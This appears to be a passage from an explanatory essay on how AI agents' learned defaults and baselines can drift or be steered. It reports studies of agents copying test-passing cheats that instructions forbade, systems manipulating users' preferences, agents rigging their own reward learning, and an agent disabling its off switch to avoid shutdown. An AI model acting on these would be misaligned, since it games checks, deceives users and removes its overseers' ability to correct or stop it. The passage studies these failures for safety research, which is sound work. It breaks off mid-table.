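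NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes using resets to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction-following. The developers made a reset when scores on held-out problems fell sharply or stopped improving. The first of eight training runs became unstable towards the end, and scores fell. After a reset with otherwise unchanged settings, the scores rose again. By the end of training, the model had gained 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

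The run after the first reset is fairly good evidence that resets can restart progress, but the developers also reset the optimiser, the part of the training software that keeps a memory of recent updates, so either change could have helped. In later runs they also changed the data, the reward or the number of sampled answers, so the final gains can't be attributed to the resets alone. During the third run the model began to repeat its answers without stopping, and the developers changed the reward to address this.

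Ackermann and colleagues compared the two kinds of reference more directly. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a small reward model during training and a larger one to judge the results. They also trained models on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

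| Task | Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5, 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

The gains on summaries are large for three of the four models, and a weaker penalty doesn't explain them. Ackermann and colleagues compared five rounds with resets at a penalty strength of 0.3 to ordinary training at 0.06, which should have the same optimum. The two policies earned roughly the same reward during training, but the larger reward model scored the policy with resets much higher. Gradually weakening the penalty around a fixed reference also helped, but less than the resets.

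Ackermann and colleagues' explanation is that if a round continues after the reward has levelled off, the policy tends to settle where small changes to its parameters make little difference to the reward. They found that the reward model is more accurate there, and a reset keeps the next round close to such places. The equivalence with a weaker penalty still holds for policies that reach the optimum, but it doesn't determine how a policy behaves during training before that point.

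The results on AlpacaFarm suggest that the benefit of resets depends on the reward. For the 1.5B model, the researchers repeated the whole procedure with three different starting policies and reward models. Resets had a lower win rate than a fixed reference in two cases (22.3 percent against 25.1, and 27.1 against 27.6) and a higher one in the third (42.4 percent against 38.5). The researchers report that resets performed best relative to their own method when the reward model was strongest. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but one would expect this pattern if resets amplify whatever the reward favours.

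Neither task was designed to detect a rare exploit like the one in the worked example. A higher win rate shows that the answers improved on average, but a particular kind of bad answer can still become more common. The best results on AlpacaFarm came from a method with no reference, which reached 59.2 percent with the 3B model. It penalises large gradients, which are a sign that the reward changes steeply around the current policy.

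Drift also occurs when training image generators. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, warn that a moving reference that follows the current model too closely lets the model drift further with each update and can make it exploit flaws in the reward. They keep a moving reference but add a second KL penalty toward the original pretrained model.

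A simplified version of the two-penalty method shows why the second penalty helps. Suppose the penalty toward the moving reference has strength β₁ and the penalty toward the original model has strength β₂. If L is the log-odds of the exploit, each round gives

L_new = (1 + β₁ L_old + β₂ L_original) / (β₁ + β₂).

The value settles at L_original + 1/β₂, which depends on the fixed reference and not on β₁. The moving reference affects how quickly the policy gets there. With β₂ = 0.5, the exploit from the table never rises above 0.7 percent, however many times the designer resets the moving reference.

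### Copying from earlier in the conversation

A language model can learn a default from its own behaviour without further training. Its basic task is to continue a text in a likely way, and in a long conversation that text includes the model's earlier answers. If those answers contain errors, more errors may be a likely continuation.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with simple addition. They gave each model a list that paired words with numbers. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

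Accuracy fell steadily as the share of earlier errors rose. Some models did worse at turn 100 even when the history contained no errors, so the length of the conversation also reduced accuracy. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but they still made more mistakes when their history contained mistakes.

Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on rewards makes models aim for success instead of a likely continuation. They also note that the models' reasoning never referred to the earlier answers. For models not trained to reason, removing the history helped, but asking them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

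A model can copy its earlier errors without collapsing. Suppose the probability of an error is a + bf, where f is the share of earlier answers that were wrong and b measures how strongly the model copies them. If b is below 1, the share of errors settles at a/(1 − b). With a = 0.01, that is 2 percent when b is 0.5 and 10 percent when b is 0.9. Copying therefore multiplies the underlying error rate a by 1/(1 − b), which becomes very large as b approaches 1.

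In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found this kind of levelling off in conversations where models played customers with a goal. At each turn, they measured how far a model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as the standard for sticking to the goal. The divergence fluctuated around a steady level. Reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6.

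This is some evidence against runaway drift, but the conversations lasted only about ten turns. Divergence can also be steady but high, and part of it reflects the difference between the two models. GPT-4.1 read the same conversation as the model under test, so if the earlier turns pushed both models in the same direction, the measure would have missed it.

### Copying from memory

Many agents keep a memory across conversations. They store past tasks with their solutions and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for a new task. This is a practical form of the retrieval default, although the agent can still ignore what it retrieves.

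Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. One answered questions about medical records by writing code, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a remembered one, the more the agent's output resembled the remembered output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

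Whether an agent benefits from learning from its own past behaviour depends on what goes into its memory. With a small, fixed set of examples, the medical agent answered 16.9 percent of questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 13.0 percent when it stored everything it did, and rose to 38.9 percent when it stored only solutions that matched the known answer. The driving agent followed the same pattern, with success rates of 40.5, 32.5 and 50.9 percent respectively. The network agent's scores varied less, from 60 to 63.3 percent.

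To check that errors were spreading through memory, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved problems but replaced its remembered actions with correct ones, and it did better straight away. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened over time, as it would if each copied error became an example for later tasks.

The filter that worked best had access to the right answers, which an agent working on new problems doesn't have. A language model acting as the filter was less reliable. It raised the medical agent's accuracy to 31.4 percent but left the driving agent at 37.0 percent, below its score with a fixed memory. Using the same filter to delete old records made two of the three agents worse. The earlier suggestion that an AI system should prefer solutions people have already approved therefore depends on how accurate the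 approval is.

An agent's error can persist after the agent deletes the rule that caused it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes agents that write general rules from their experience and store them. If an agent follows a faulty rule and stores a record of what it did, a new rule it later writes from that record may repeat the fault.

One solution is to keep the records of past tasks but discard the rules after each use. Discarding the rules worked better than storing them in all four settings tested. With Llama 4 Scout, success in a simulated household rose from 26.7 to 54.7 percent. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the same change raised it only from 92.7 to 96.0 percent.

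These comparisons show that stored rules can do harm. They are less direct evidence that faulty rules lead to more faulty rules, since on that point Wang and colleagues have only associations between earlier and later rules. The agents also benefited from remembering their own conduct. Across nine settings, a standard agent with no memory of earlier tasks succeeded about 41 percent of the time, one that retrieved plain records succeeded 53.5 percent of the time, and the version that wrote temporary rules succeeded 59.9 percent of the time.

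### Copying accepted cheating

The most worrying evidence concerns misconduct that some check has approved. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by returning the expected answer for that input. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

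When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, in which code that passed the visible tests was labelled "accepted". Of the agents who saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat, presented either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents cheated when it was presented as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 (86 percent) did when it was presented as their own. These agents used a reasoning model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the protection that reasoning gave against copying addition errors did not extend to copying a successful cheat.

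Agents might copy an accepted cheat because the label makes it seem permitted or because the code shows them how to do it, and both reasons appear to matter. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. The translation firm's records, discussed earlier, made a poor default because they left out the requests it had refused. Vaid's results suggest that including rejected actions also carries a risk, because the record can teach an agent how to carry them out.

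The habit sometimes carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, so most of the effect depended on seeing the original conversation.

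Vaid also tested how far cheating spread without any labels, in networks of 256 agents that could each see the code of six neighbours. In the first round after a cheat was planted, 11 percent of agents cheated, rising to 30 percent three rounds later. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test and did not copy the cheat. Every task in the study was a programming problem with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

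## When an agent gains by shifting its own default

An agent that copies old errors from its memory changes its default without trying to. It would act the same way if its designer secretly stopped saving its records, because its choices don't depend on what those records will later contain. An agent with an incentive to shift its default, by contrast, takes an action it would otherwise reject, because the action will leave it with a more convenient default.

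### Conditions for an incentive

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test that separates the two cases. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if being able to choose its effect on that variable, independently of its other effects, would make a difference to how well it does. Here the variable is the agent's default in some later period. If the agent gains nothing from having one default instead of another, any change in the default is drift.

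An agent can gain by shifting its default only if three things are true:

- Its present conduct affects its later default.
- The later default affects what the agent may do, or how the designer scores it.
- The agent values those later periods.

A causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what, makes the first two conditions easy to check. One path must run from the agent's decision to the later default, and another from that default to the agent's utility. Designers can easily miss the second path. *Agent Incentives* (2021) establishes that a diagram shows the right incentives only if it includes every real effect of a variable on utility, so a designer who draws the default as fixed will find no incentive for the agent to change it.

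The paths show only that an incentive is possible. Under the definition in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), the agent must also be able to benefit from controlling the variable, which depends on the model's numerical values.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can change what their users want. Under its definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if *every* optimal policy makes the user's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. If even one optimal policy lets the preferences develop as they would have anyway, the system may still influence them, but it can act optimally without doing so.

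### A detour that pays for itself

Suppose the agent's default is 0 on the line where the ideal is 3 under model A and 7 under model B, and each action it takes becomes its next default. The agent thinks B is much more likely to be right, so it picks the permitted action with the lowest loss under B. It still can't ignore A, because A remains plausible.

The permitted set is (0, 6), so the agent moves to just below 6. It then has to stay there unless evidence rules out A, and under B it loses about 1 in every period.

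A default of −4 would permit everything up to 10. If the agent could establish that default in one period, it would lose 11 in that period, move to 7 in the next, and lose nothing more.

| Number of periods | Total loss under B, going straight to just below 6 | Total loss under B, going through −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 5 | 5 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 | 20 | 11 |
| 100 | 100 | 11 |

If the agent takes the detour, it loses an extra 10 at the start and gains 1 in each later period, so it breaks even after about 11 periods. More generally, a detour that loses an extra K at the start and gains g in each later period leaves the agent better off if there are more than K/g later periods.

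The agent doesn't need to go as far as −4, because any default to the left of −1 permits 7. The shortest detour therefore incurs a loss of just over 8 and comes out ahead after about 8 periods. An agent that discounts the future gains from a detour only if it is fairly patient. If each period counts for γ times as much as the one before, going straight to just below 6 gives a total loss of 1/(1 − γ). The detour through −4 is better than that if γ is above 10/11, or about 0.91, and the shortest detour is better if γ is above about 0.875.

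Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same structure. A system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob, who dislikes them at first but comes to want them. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so influencing Bob gives a positive total reward from the third step on. They also prove a result for a simple class of problems where a system can permanently change a user's preferences. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, influence is optimal over a long enough horizon, however large the initial penalty.

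How fast the default changes also matters. If the default is a running average that moves a tenth of the way toward each new action, an agent that always picks the best permitted action under B tightens its own limits. Its first action is just below 6, which moves the default to 0.6 and lowers the upper limit to 5.4. After ten periods the limit is about 3.3, and it keeps falling toward 3, where the loss under B is 4.

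This agent has more to gain from a worse default, but behaving badly is a poor way to get one. A first period at −4 instead of just below 6 loses the agent an extra 10 and lowers the next default by 1. The benefit shrinks by a fifth each period, so it totals 5 over all later periods. A longer spell of bad conduct also recovers at most half of the loss it causes. In this example, then, a slow average removes the incentive to behave badly, though the agent would still gain from any way of lowering the default that involved a smaller loss.

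### Channels that the rule does not screen

The rule blocks the detour through −4, because −4 is worse than 0 under both models. The agent can't reach −4 in small steps either, since every permitted move must improve on the original default. It can make −4 its default only through a channel that the rule doesn't cover.

An agent can shift its default by choosing which demonstrations to request. Suppose a household robot learns its default from the people it questions, and one careless family member would choose −4 while everyone else would choose 0. If the designer applies the rule to the robot's physical actions but not to its questions, the robot is free to question only the careless person. If it asks what that person *would* do, nobody has to act at −4, so the initial loss of 11 disappears and the robot can go straight to 7.

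An agent can also gain by not asking for more demonstrations. Suppose it has learned a default of −4 from a small record, and it can predict that the next few demonstrations would raise this to 0. The better default would no longer permit 7, so an agent that wants to be at 7 would put off asking and lose nothing by waiting.

An agent can also shift its default by exploring. Learning agents often try actions whose results they don't yet know, and a designer may exempt these trials from the rule so that the agent can learn. If the record doesn't mark them as trials, they become part of the default. An agent that is free to explore anywhere doesn't need the detour through −4. It can try 7 once, and a last-action default then keeps it there. The detour is more useful when the agent can get poor examples but not examples of exactly what it wants.

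The agent may also influence the demonstrator. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant trained to maximise the future satisfaction of Alice, who has asked for help with eating more healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than encouraging better habits, and Alice ends up content with fast food. If the assistant learned its default from Alice's behaviour, it would then be copying demonstrations of unhealthy eating.

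A designer could extend the rule to questions and conversation, but a test of immediate effects handles them poorly. Asking a question may change nothing in the current period, so it ties with doing nothing under every model. A strict rule would then forbid every question, while one that allows ties would permit them all, including those that shift the default.

A KL penalty lowers the agent's score for taking the detour but doesn't rule it out. In the earlier example of reference resets, a reward exploit started with a probability of 0.001 and earned a reward of 1, with β at 0.5. Under the original reference, the agent's best possible score in one round, after the penalty, is about 0.003. If it uses the exploit half the time instead, its score is −0.88. But if the designer then makes this policy the new reference, the agent can score 0.72 in every later round. Two later rounds are enough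 to make up for the low first score, even if the designer never resets the reference again.

### Testing the whole plan

Suppose the designer applies the unanimity rule to complete plans and compares each one with staying at the original default for the same number of periods. Staying at 0 for T periods costs 3T under model A. The detour costs 7 in the first period and 4 in each of the others, for a total of

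7 + 4(T − 1) = 4T + 3.

This is more than 3T however long the plan lasts, so model A rules it out. Shifting the default at no cost wouldn't help, because a plan that spends every period at 7 has a cost of 4T under A.

No plan that passes the test does better under B than going straight to just below 6, so the agent gains nothing by shifting its default. A plan that passes must lose less than 3T under A. Since any action's losses under the two models add up to at least 4, the plan loses more than T under B.

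This protection works only if the agent's models predict how a question or a conversation will change its later conduct. Otherwise, the test will miss the harm. The designer must also keep comparing plans with the original default. If each period's comparison uses the current default instead, an agent that has somehow reached −4 may go on to 7, because both models rank 7 above −4.

Carroll and colleagues propose a similar test called unambiguous desirability. A policy passes if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Often, though, only doing nothing passes, as in Bob's case. The same problem arises on the line when the original default is 5, which loses 2 per period under each model. A plan would have to lose less than 2T under each model, but its losses under the two models add up to at least 4T, so no plan passes.

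### The first move into the disputed region

An agent can also gain by choosing which default to make permanent. With a last-action default, it chooses the first point it reaches between 3 and 7.

Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 5 for being at 3, but only in the first period. An agent that considers only that period takes the bonus, since 5 outweighs the loss of 4 under B. It then loses 4 in every later period. Over ten periods its net loss is 35, compared with 10 if it had gone to just below 6. An agent that looks ahead would refuse any bonus of less than 30.

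Looking ahead also discourages small steps. If the agent first moves to 1 to see what happens, the best position it can then reach is just below 5, where its loss under B is about 2 instead of 1. So the agent gains by making one large move, though a designer would usually prefer small steps.

A more serious problem is that an agent that expects its priorities to change has a reason to act before they do. Suppose it favours B today but knows that a correction from its designers will make it favour A tomorrow. If it moves to just below 6 today, it can't go to 3 tomorrow, because 3 is worse under B. Acting early is therefore worthwhile by its present standards. A designer can prevent this by leaving the default at 0 until the correction is complete.

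Carroll and colleagues describe a similar lock-in when a system learns a person's preferences once and then optimises for them. If the system learns Bob's preferences after he has come to want conspiracy theories, its best policy is to keep him wanting them. If he lost interest for some other reason, the system would try to change him back. Asking Bob again later might not help, since he may repeat the preferences the system has maintained.

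### Decision-makers who foresee their effect

Economists have studied people whose choices change the standard by which they judge those choices. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, compare two ways of deciding. In the standard procedure, a person accounts for how each action will change their state of mind or reference point. In the behavioural procedure, the person treats it as fixed, even though their action will change it.

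The first example is a person deciding whether to drink. Drinking has a payoff of 1, and being drunk has a payoff of −2. If they treat their state as fixed, they drink, because drinking adds 1 whether they are drunk or sober, and they end up with −1. If they foresee that drinking will make them drunk, they stay sober and get 0.

In another example, someone can pay a small cost to switch to a different energy supplier. The new supplier is better in one respect and worse in another, and the person feels losses more strongly than gains. If losses count three times as much, Dalton and Ghosal's formulas give these payoffs:

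| Choice | Judged from the current supplier | Judged from the new supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | −4 |
| Switch | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A customer who treats their present reference point as fixed compares 1 with 0.5 and stays, while one who foresees that the new supplier will become the reference point compares 1 with 1.5 and switches.

The same distinction applies to an agent with a learned default. An agent that takes its default as given goes from 0 to just below 6, and it would take the temporary bonus for being at 3. An agent that foresees how its conduct will change its default compares whole courses of action and looks for a way to reach −4 first. Dalton and Ghosal also extend their framework to people who foresee only part of the change in their state. An agent that looks only five periods ahead, for example, would not accept the loss of 11.

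Dalton and Ghosal treat foresight as the standard of good decision-making because the person who chooses also bears the consequences. But foresight can work against a designer who uses a default to restrain an agent, because it can help the agent escape the restraint. Foresight still gives the agent less freedom than it gives the customer, who can choose any supplier and adopt the matching reference point at once. The agent's current default limits where it can go next.

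Dalton and Ghosal also describe the two procedures as a game between one self that chooses actions and another that sets the state of mind. In the standard procedure, the acting self moves first and anticipates the other's reply. In the behavioural procedure, each self takes the other's choice as given. For a learned default, the second player is the algorithm that turns the record into a default. It always responds in the same way, so a foresighted agent can easily predict it.

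### Learning processes an agent can rig

Agents that learn their own goals face a closely related problem. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns which reward function to maximise while it is acting. The paper defines two properties that would stop the agent from steering its learning towards a convenient reward function.

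A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Write μ for a possible environment and h for the complete history of actions and observations. Then for every reward function R,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible environments. The history affects what the agent believes about the environment, but it has no other effect on R. A process is unriggable if it meets a weaker condition, that the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is riggable.

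Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy and pays 10, compared with 1 for the doctor's. The class of the learning process depends on what the child believes about the parents:

- If the parents are sure to agree, and either answer is equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
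- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But the process is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the result depends on whom the child asks.
- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child is choosing a career by choosing a parent.

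A riggable process can make an agent accept a loss under every reward function it might learn. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. This resembles the detour through −4, in which the agent accepts a first period that is worse under both models. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse on every reward function it might learn. For every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to choose such a policy.

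An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it gains when the other side wins. The chance of a reward for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

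Armstrong and colleagues tested the parental example in a small simulated grid, where the agent can walk to a parent, some money or a stethoscope, and each step costs 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent still went to ask her before collecting the money. This earned 9.5, while going directly to the money would have earned 9.9 for a banker. The agent asked because the learning process counted only answers the agent had received, even when it could predict them.

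When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Without an answer, its reward function remained an even mixture of the two possible reward functions, so it went to the money for an apparent reward of 4.9. Under the reward function both parents would have given it, the agent earned −0.1, but it could have earned 0.9 by going to the stethoscope. The agent that delays asking for demonstrations to keep its default at −4 is doing much the same thing.

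### From reward functions to defaults

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss defaults, but their definitions also apply if the learning process produces a default instead of a reward function. A default is then uninfluenceable if it depends only on facts the agent cannot change, and riggable if the agent's policy affects the expected default.

The condition for being unriggable is less useful after this change. With reward functions, the agent's expected score depends only on the average of the functions it might learn, but permitted sets can't be averaged in the same way. Suppose the agent can learn from one of two demonstrators. The first always chooses 3, and the second is equally likely to be someone who always chooses 0 or someone who always chooses 6. The expected default is 3 in both cases. With the first demonstrator, the agent can't move from 3, and its loss under B is 4. With the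 second, it can move from 0 to just below 6 or stay at 6, so its loss is about 1 either way. An agent that favours B would therefore choose the second demonstrator, even though this doesn't change the expected default.

The table applies the definitions to the kinds of learned default described so far.

| Learned default | Class | How the agent could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of a record that predates the agent | Uninfluenceable | Only if the designer retrains it on newer data |
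| Bayesian model of a demonstrator whose habits are fixed | Uninfluenceable, if the model allows for how the agent chose its questions | By leaving questions unasked |
| Frequencies counted from demonstrations the agent requested | Riggable | By choosing whom to ask, and when |
| Live mentor's choice | Riggable if the agent can influence the mentor | By persuasion |
| Last action or running average | Riggable | By acting |
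| Retrieval from memory | Riggable | By acting, or by choosing what to store |
| Reference reset | Riggable | By changing its policy before the reset |

If the demonstrator's habits are fixed and the model of them is sound, the agent cannot choose questions that push a Bayesian estimate in a direction it could predict in advance. It can still leave the estimate uncertain, though, and a default based on an uncertain estimate may permit more than a default based on an accurate one. An estimate based on simple frequencies can also be pushed in a predictable direction. If the robot questions only the careless member of the family, counting the answers will make −4 look like normal behaviour.

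These classes describe what an agent *could* do, so an agent won't necessarily rig a riggable default. The slow running average is riggable, but in the example the agent would lose more by behaving badly than it could recover.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. They propose a counterfactual way to make any process uninfluenceable, but the designer must settle a good deal in advance. So designers who want people to keep correcting the default must accept some risk that the agent will influence the corrections.

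### Baselines that move with the agent

Researchers who study side-effect penalties compare fixed and moving defaults, which they call baselines. The baseline may be the state of the world at the start, the state it would have reached if the agent had never acted, or the state it would reach if the agent stopped acting now. Only the third depends on what the agent has already done.

Researchers first moved away from fixed baselines because these also created bad incentives. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tests an agent in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three penalties tested made the agent take the sushi off the belt, because otherwise the customer would eat it, which is an irreversible change.

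A baseline in which the agent has never acted avoids this problem but creates another. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a robot that is rewarded for rescuing objects from the rubbish. The robot might rescue a vase, collect the reward, and then throw the vase away, because the vase would have been destroyed without the robot. Several penalties produced this behaviour in the conveyor-belt experiments, with a vase in place of the sushi. The paper introduced the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalised for each change only once and has no reason to undo it. In the same experiments, none of the penalties with this baseline led the agent to put the vase back.

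The disadvantage of a moving baseline is that it can come to include the effects of the agent's own mistakes. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door.

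Designers try to fix this by predicting the later effects of each action and penalizing the agent for them immediately. Suppose the penalty is 10 for the broken vase and 1 for the effort of closing the door. The agent receives the penalty of 10 when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Its total penalty is therefore 10 if it leaves the door open and at least 11 if it closes it. With a baseline fixed at the start, the total is still 10 if it leaves the door open, but only 1 if it closes it.

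Krakovna's 2020 post on baselines, which Flo summarised for the Alignment Newsletter, gives a similar example with a car. If the agent does nothing once the car is moving, the car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. The stepwise baseline treats the collision as the default outcome, so the agent gets no extra penalty for hitting the pedestrian and might even be penalised for stopping.

In the examples so far, the baseline changes as a by-product of the task, since the agent has to open the door or start the car anyway. The agent has an incentive to shift the baseline if it can make a harmful change for a small penalty and then benefit from the new baseline. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. If the penalty measures effects only one step ahead, disabling the switch immediately is penalized very little, because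 an agent that waits could still disable it at the next step. With the discount factor they used, the penalty is 1, compared with 250 if disabling the switch is compared with actually being shut down. In their tests, the agent with the one-step penalty disabled the switch.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend returning to a baseline that starts before the agent's first action. To stop the agent from undoing its own work, they suggest rewarding it for as long as the task remains done, so that it would lose the reward if it threw the vase away. Where this isn't feasible, the online post suggests restarting the baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. The agent then has some control over when the baseline restarts, and any damage it does before earning the reward becomes part of the new baseline. The post therefore adds a prediction of later effects at each restart.

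A commenter on that post suggested replacing "do nothing" with a simpler trained policy that represents normal behaviour. A policy trained on ordinary driving would brake at the red light, so it would be a better default for the moving car. But if the comparison still started from the agent's current position, the default outcome would include any damage the agent had already done.

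## How people and firms behave when past conduct sets their baseline

Worked examples can show when an agent would gain by shifting its own default, but not whether real decision-makers do it. People and firms often face a baseline that depends on what they did before. For example, a law usually stays in force until legislators agree to replace it, and a planner may base a factory's next target on its last output. Economists have studied these cases in theory and in laboratory experiments, and regulators have investigated firms that inflated a baseline for money.

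### A committee member with a veto

*Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) models three people, one of whom has a veto, who repeatedly divide a fixed sum. In each round, a random draw picks one of them to propose a division. The proposal passes if the veto holder and at least one other person vote for it. Otherwise, the previous round's division applies again.

In the equilibrium that Nunnari constructs, the veto player eventually gets nearly everything, whatever the starting division. When proposing, the veto player needs only one other vote and wins it from whichever member will accept the least. A far-sighted member asks for extra, because a larger share for the veto player today leaves less for anyone else to claim later. This slows the veto player's gains but doesn't stop them.

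On the way there, the veto player may vote for a cut in their own share. Let s_v be the veto player's current share, s_p the share of the poorer of the other two members, and δ the weight that everyone gives to the next round relative to this one. The veto player will accept a division that leaves one of the others with nothing as long as their own share is at least

s_v − δ s_p / (3 − 2δ),

or zero if this is negative.

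Suppose there are 60 tokens, δ is 0.75, and the current division gives the veto player 20 and the others 30 and 10. The veto player will accept 15, so the proposer takes 45 and the third member gets nothing. When the veto player next proposes, they can win the third member's vote with 22.5 tokens and keep 37.5. Under the old division, winning a vote would have taken at least 30 tokens, leaving them no more than 30. The veto player accepts a loss because the new default lets them do better later, as with the detour through −4 in the previous section.

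An earlier version of the paper, Nunnari's *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* (2018), also analyses a committee that decides only once. In that committee the veto player never votes for a smaller share, so when decisions repeat, the veto player accepts a cut only because of how it changes the next default.

Nunnari tested the model on 96 students in San Diego, who divided 60 tokens, worth $2, in each round. A die roll determined whether the game continued, with a chance of 3/4 in half of the sessions and 1/2 in the others. Nunnari treats committees with the higher chance as more patient. The veto player's average share rose over time in both kinds of committee, and faster in the less patient ones. The table shows how often each type of division was still in place after another round.

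| Current division | More patient committees | Less patient committees |
|---|---|---|
| At least two-thirds to the veto player | 98% | 97% |
| At least a quarter to everyone | 80% | 55% |
| Mostly shared by the two members without a veto | 67% | 29% |

The first row fits the theory, but the other two don't, because the model predicts that committees will abandon those divisions immediately. Nunnari shows that if δ is above 0.68, there are other equilibria in which everyone keeps a share. These equilibria might explain why even divisions lasted in the more patient committees, but they can't easily explain the 55 percent in the less patient ones, where δ was 0.5 and no such division is stable in any equilibrium.

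The evidence that veto players accept cuts is also weak. When another member's proposal passed, the veto player's share rose by an average of 3.9 tokens in the more patient committees and 6.8 in the less patient ones, although the model predicts that it never rises. These are averages, so some veto players may still have accepted cuts.

Their votes are a better sign of foresight. For a given change in their own share, veto players were about 0.7 percentage points less likely to support a proposal for each extra token it gave the third member. This makes sense if they wanted to be able to win that member's vote with fewer tokens later. But the effect was the same size in both kinds of committee, whereas the model predicts a larger effect where the players are more patient.

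### A fixed default compared with the last agreement

All of Nunnari's committees had a default that moved, so the experiment can't show what they would have done with a fixed one. Duffy and Kim (2025), in *Public good bargaining under mandatory and discretionary rules*, made that comparison with 150 students. They worked in pairs, dividing 100 points in each round between a group account and two private accounts. A student with X points in their private account and Y in the group account earned

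X + θ ln Y,

where θ was 25 for one member of the pair and 40 for the other. One student proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it.

After a rejection, both private accounts received nothing. With the fixed default, the group account fell to one point, which is worth nothing because ln 1 = 0. With the moving default, it stayed at the level the pair had last agreed on.

A selfish proposer facing the fixed default should put θ points into the group account, since any further point is worth more in their own account. The moving default gives them another reason to contribute, because the two students had a 40 percent chance of swapping roles in each new round. A student who has lost the right to propose can reject a bad offer and still benefit from a high group amount set earlier. The theory predicts that the amount will rise to almost 65, the level at which the pair's total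 earnings are highest. In a third treatment, Duffy and Kim raised the higher θ to 55, which raises that level to 80.

| | Fixed default, θ = 25 and 40 | Last agreement, θ = 25 and 40 | Last agreement, θ = 25 and 55 |
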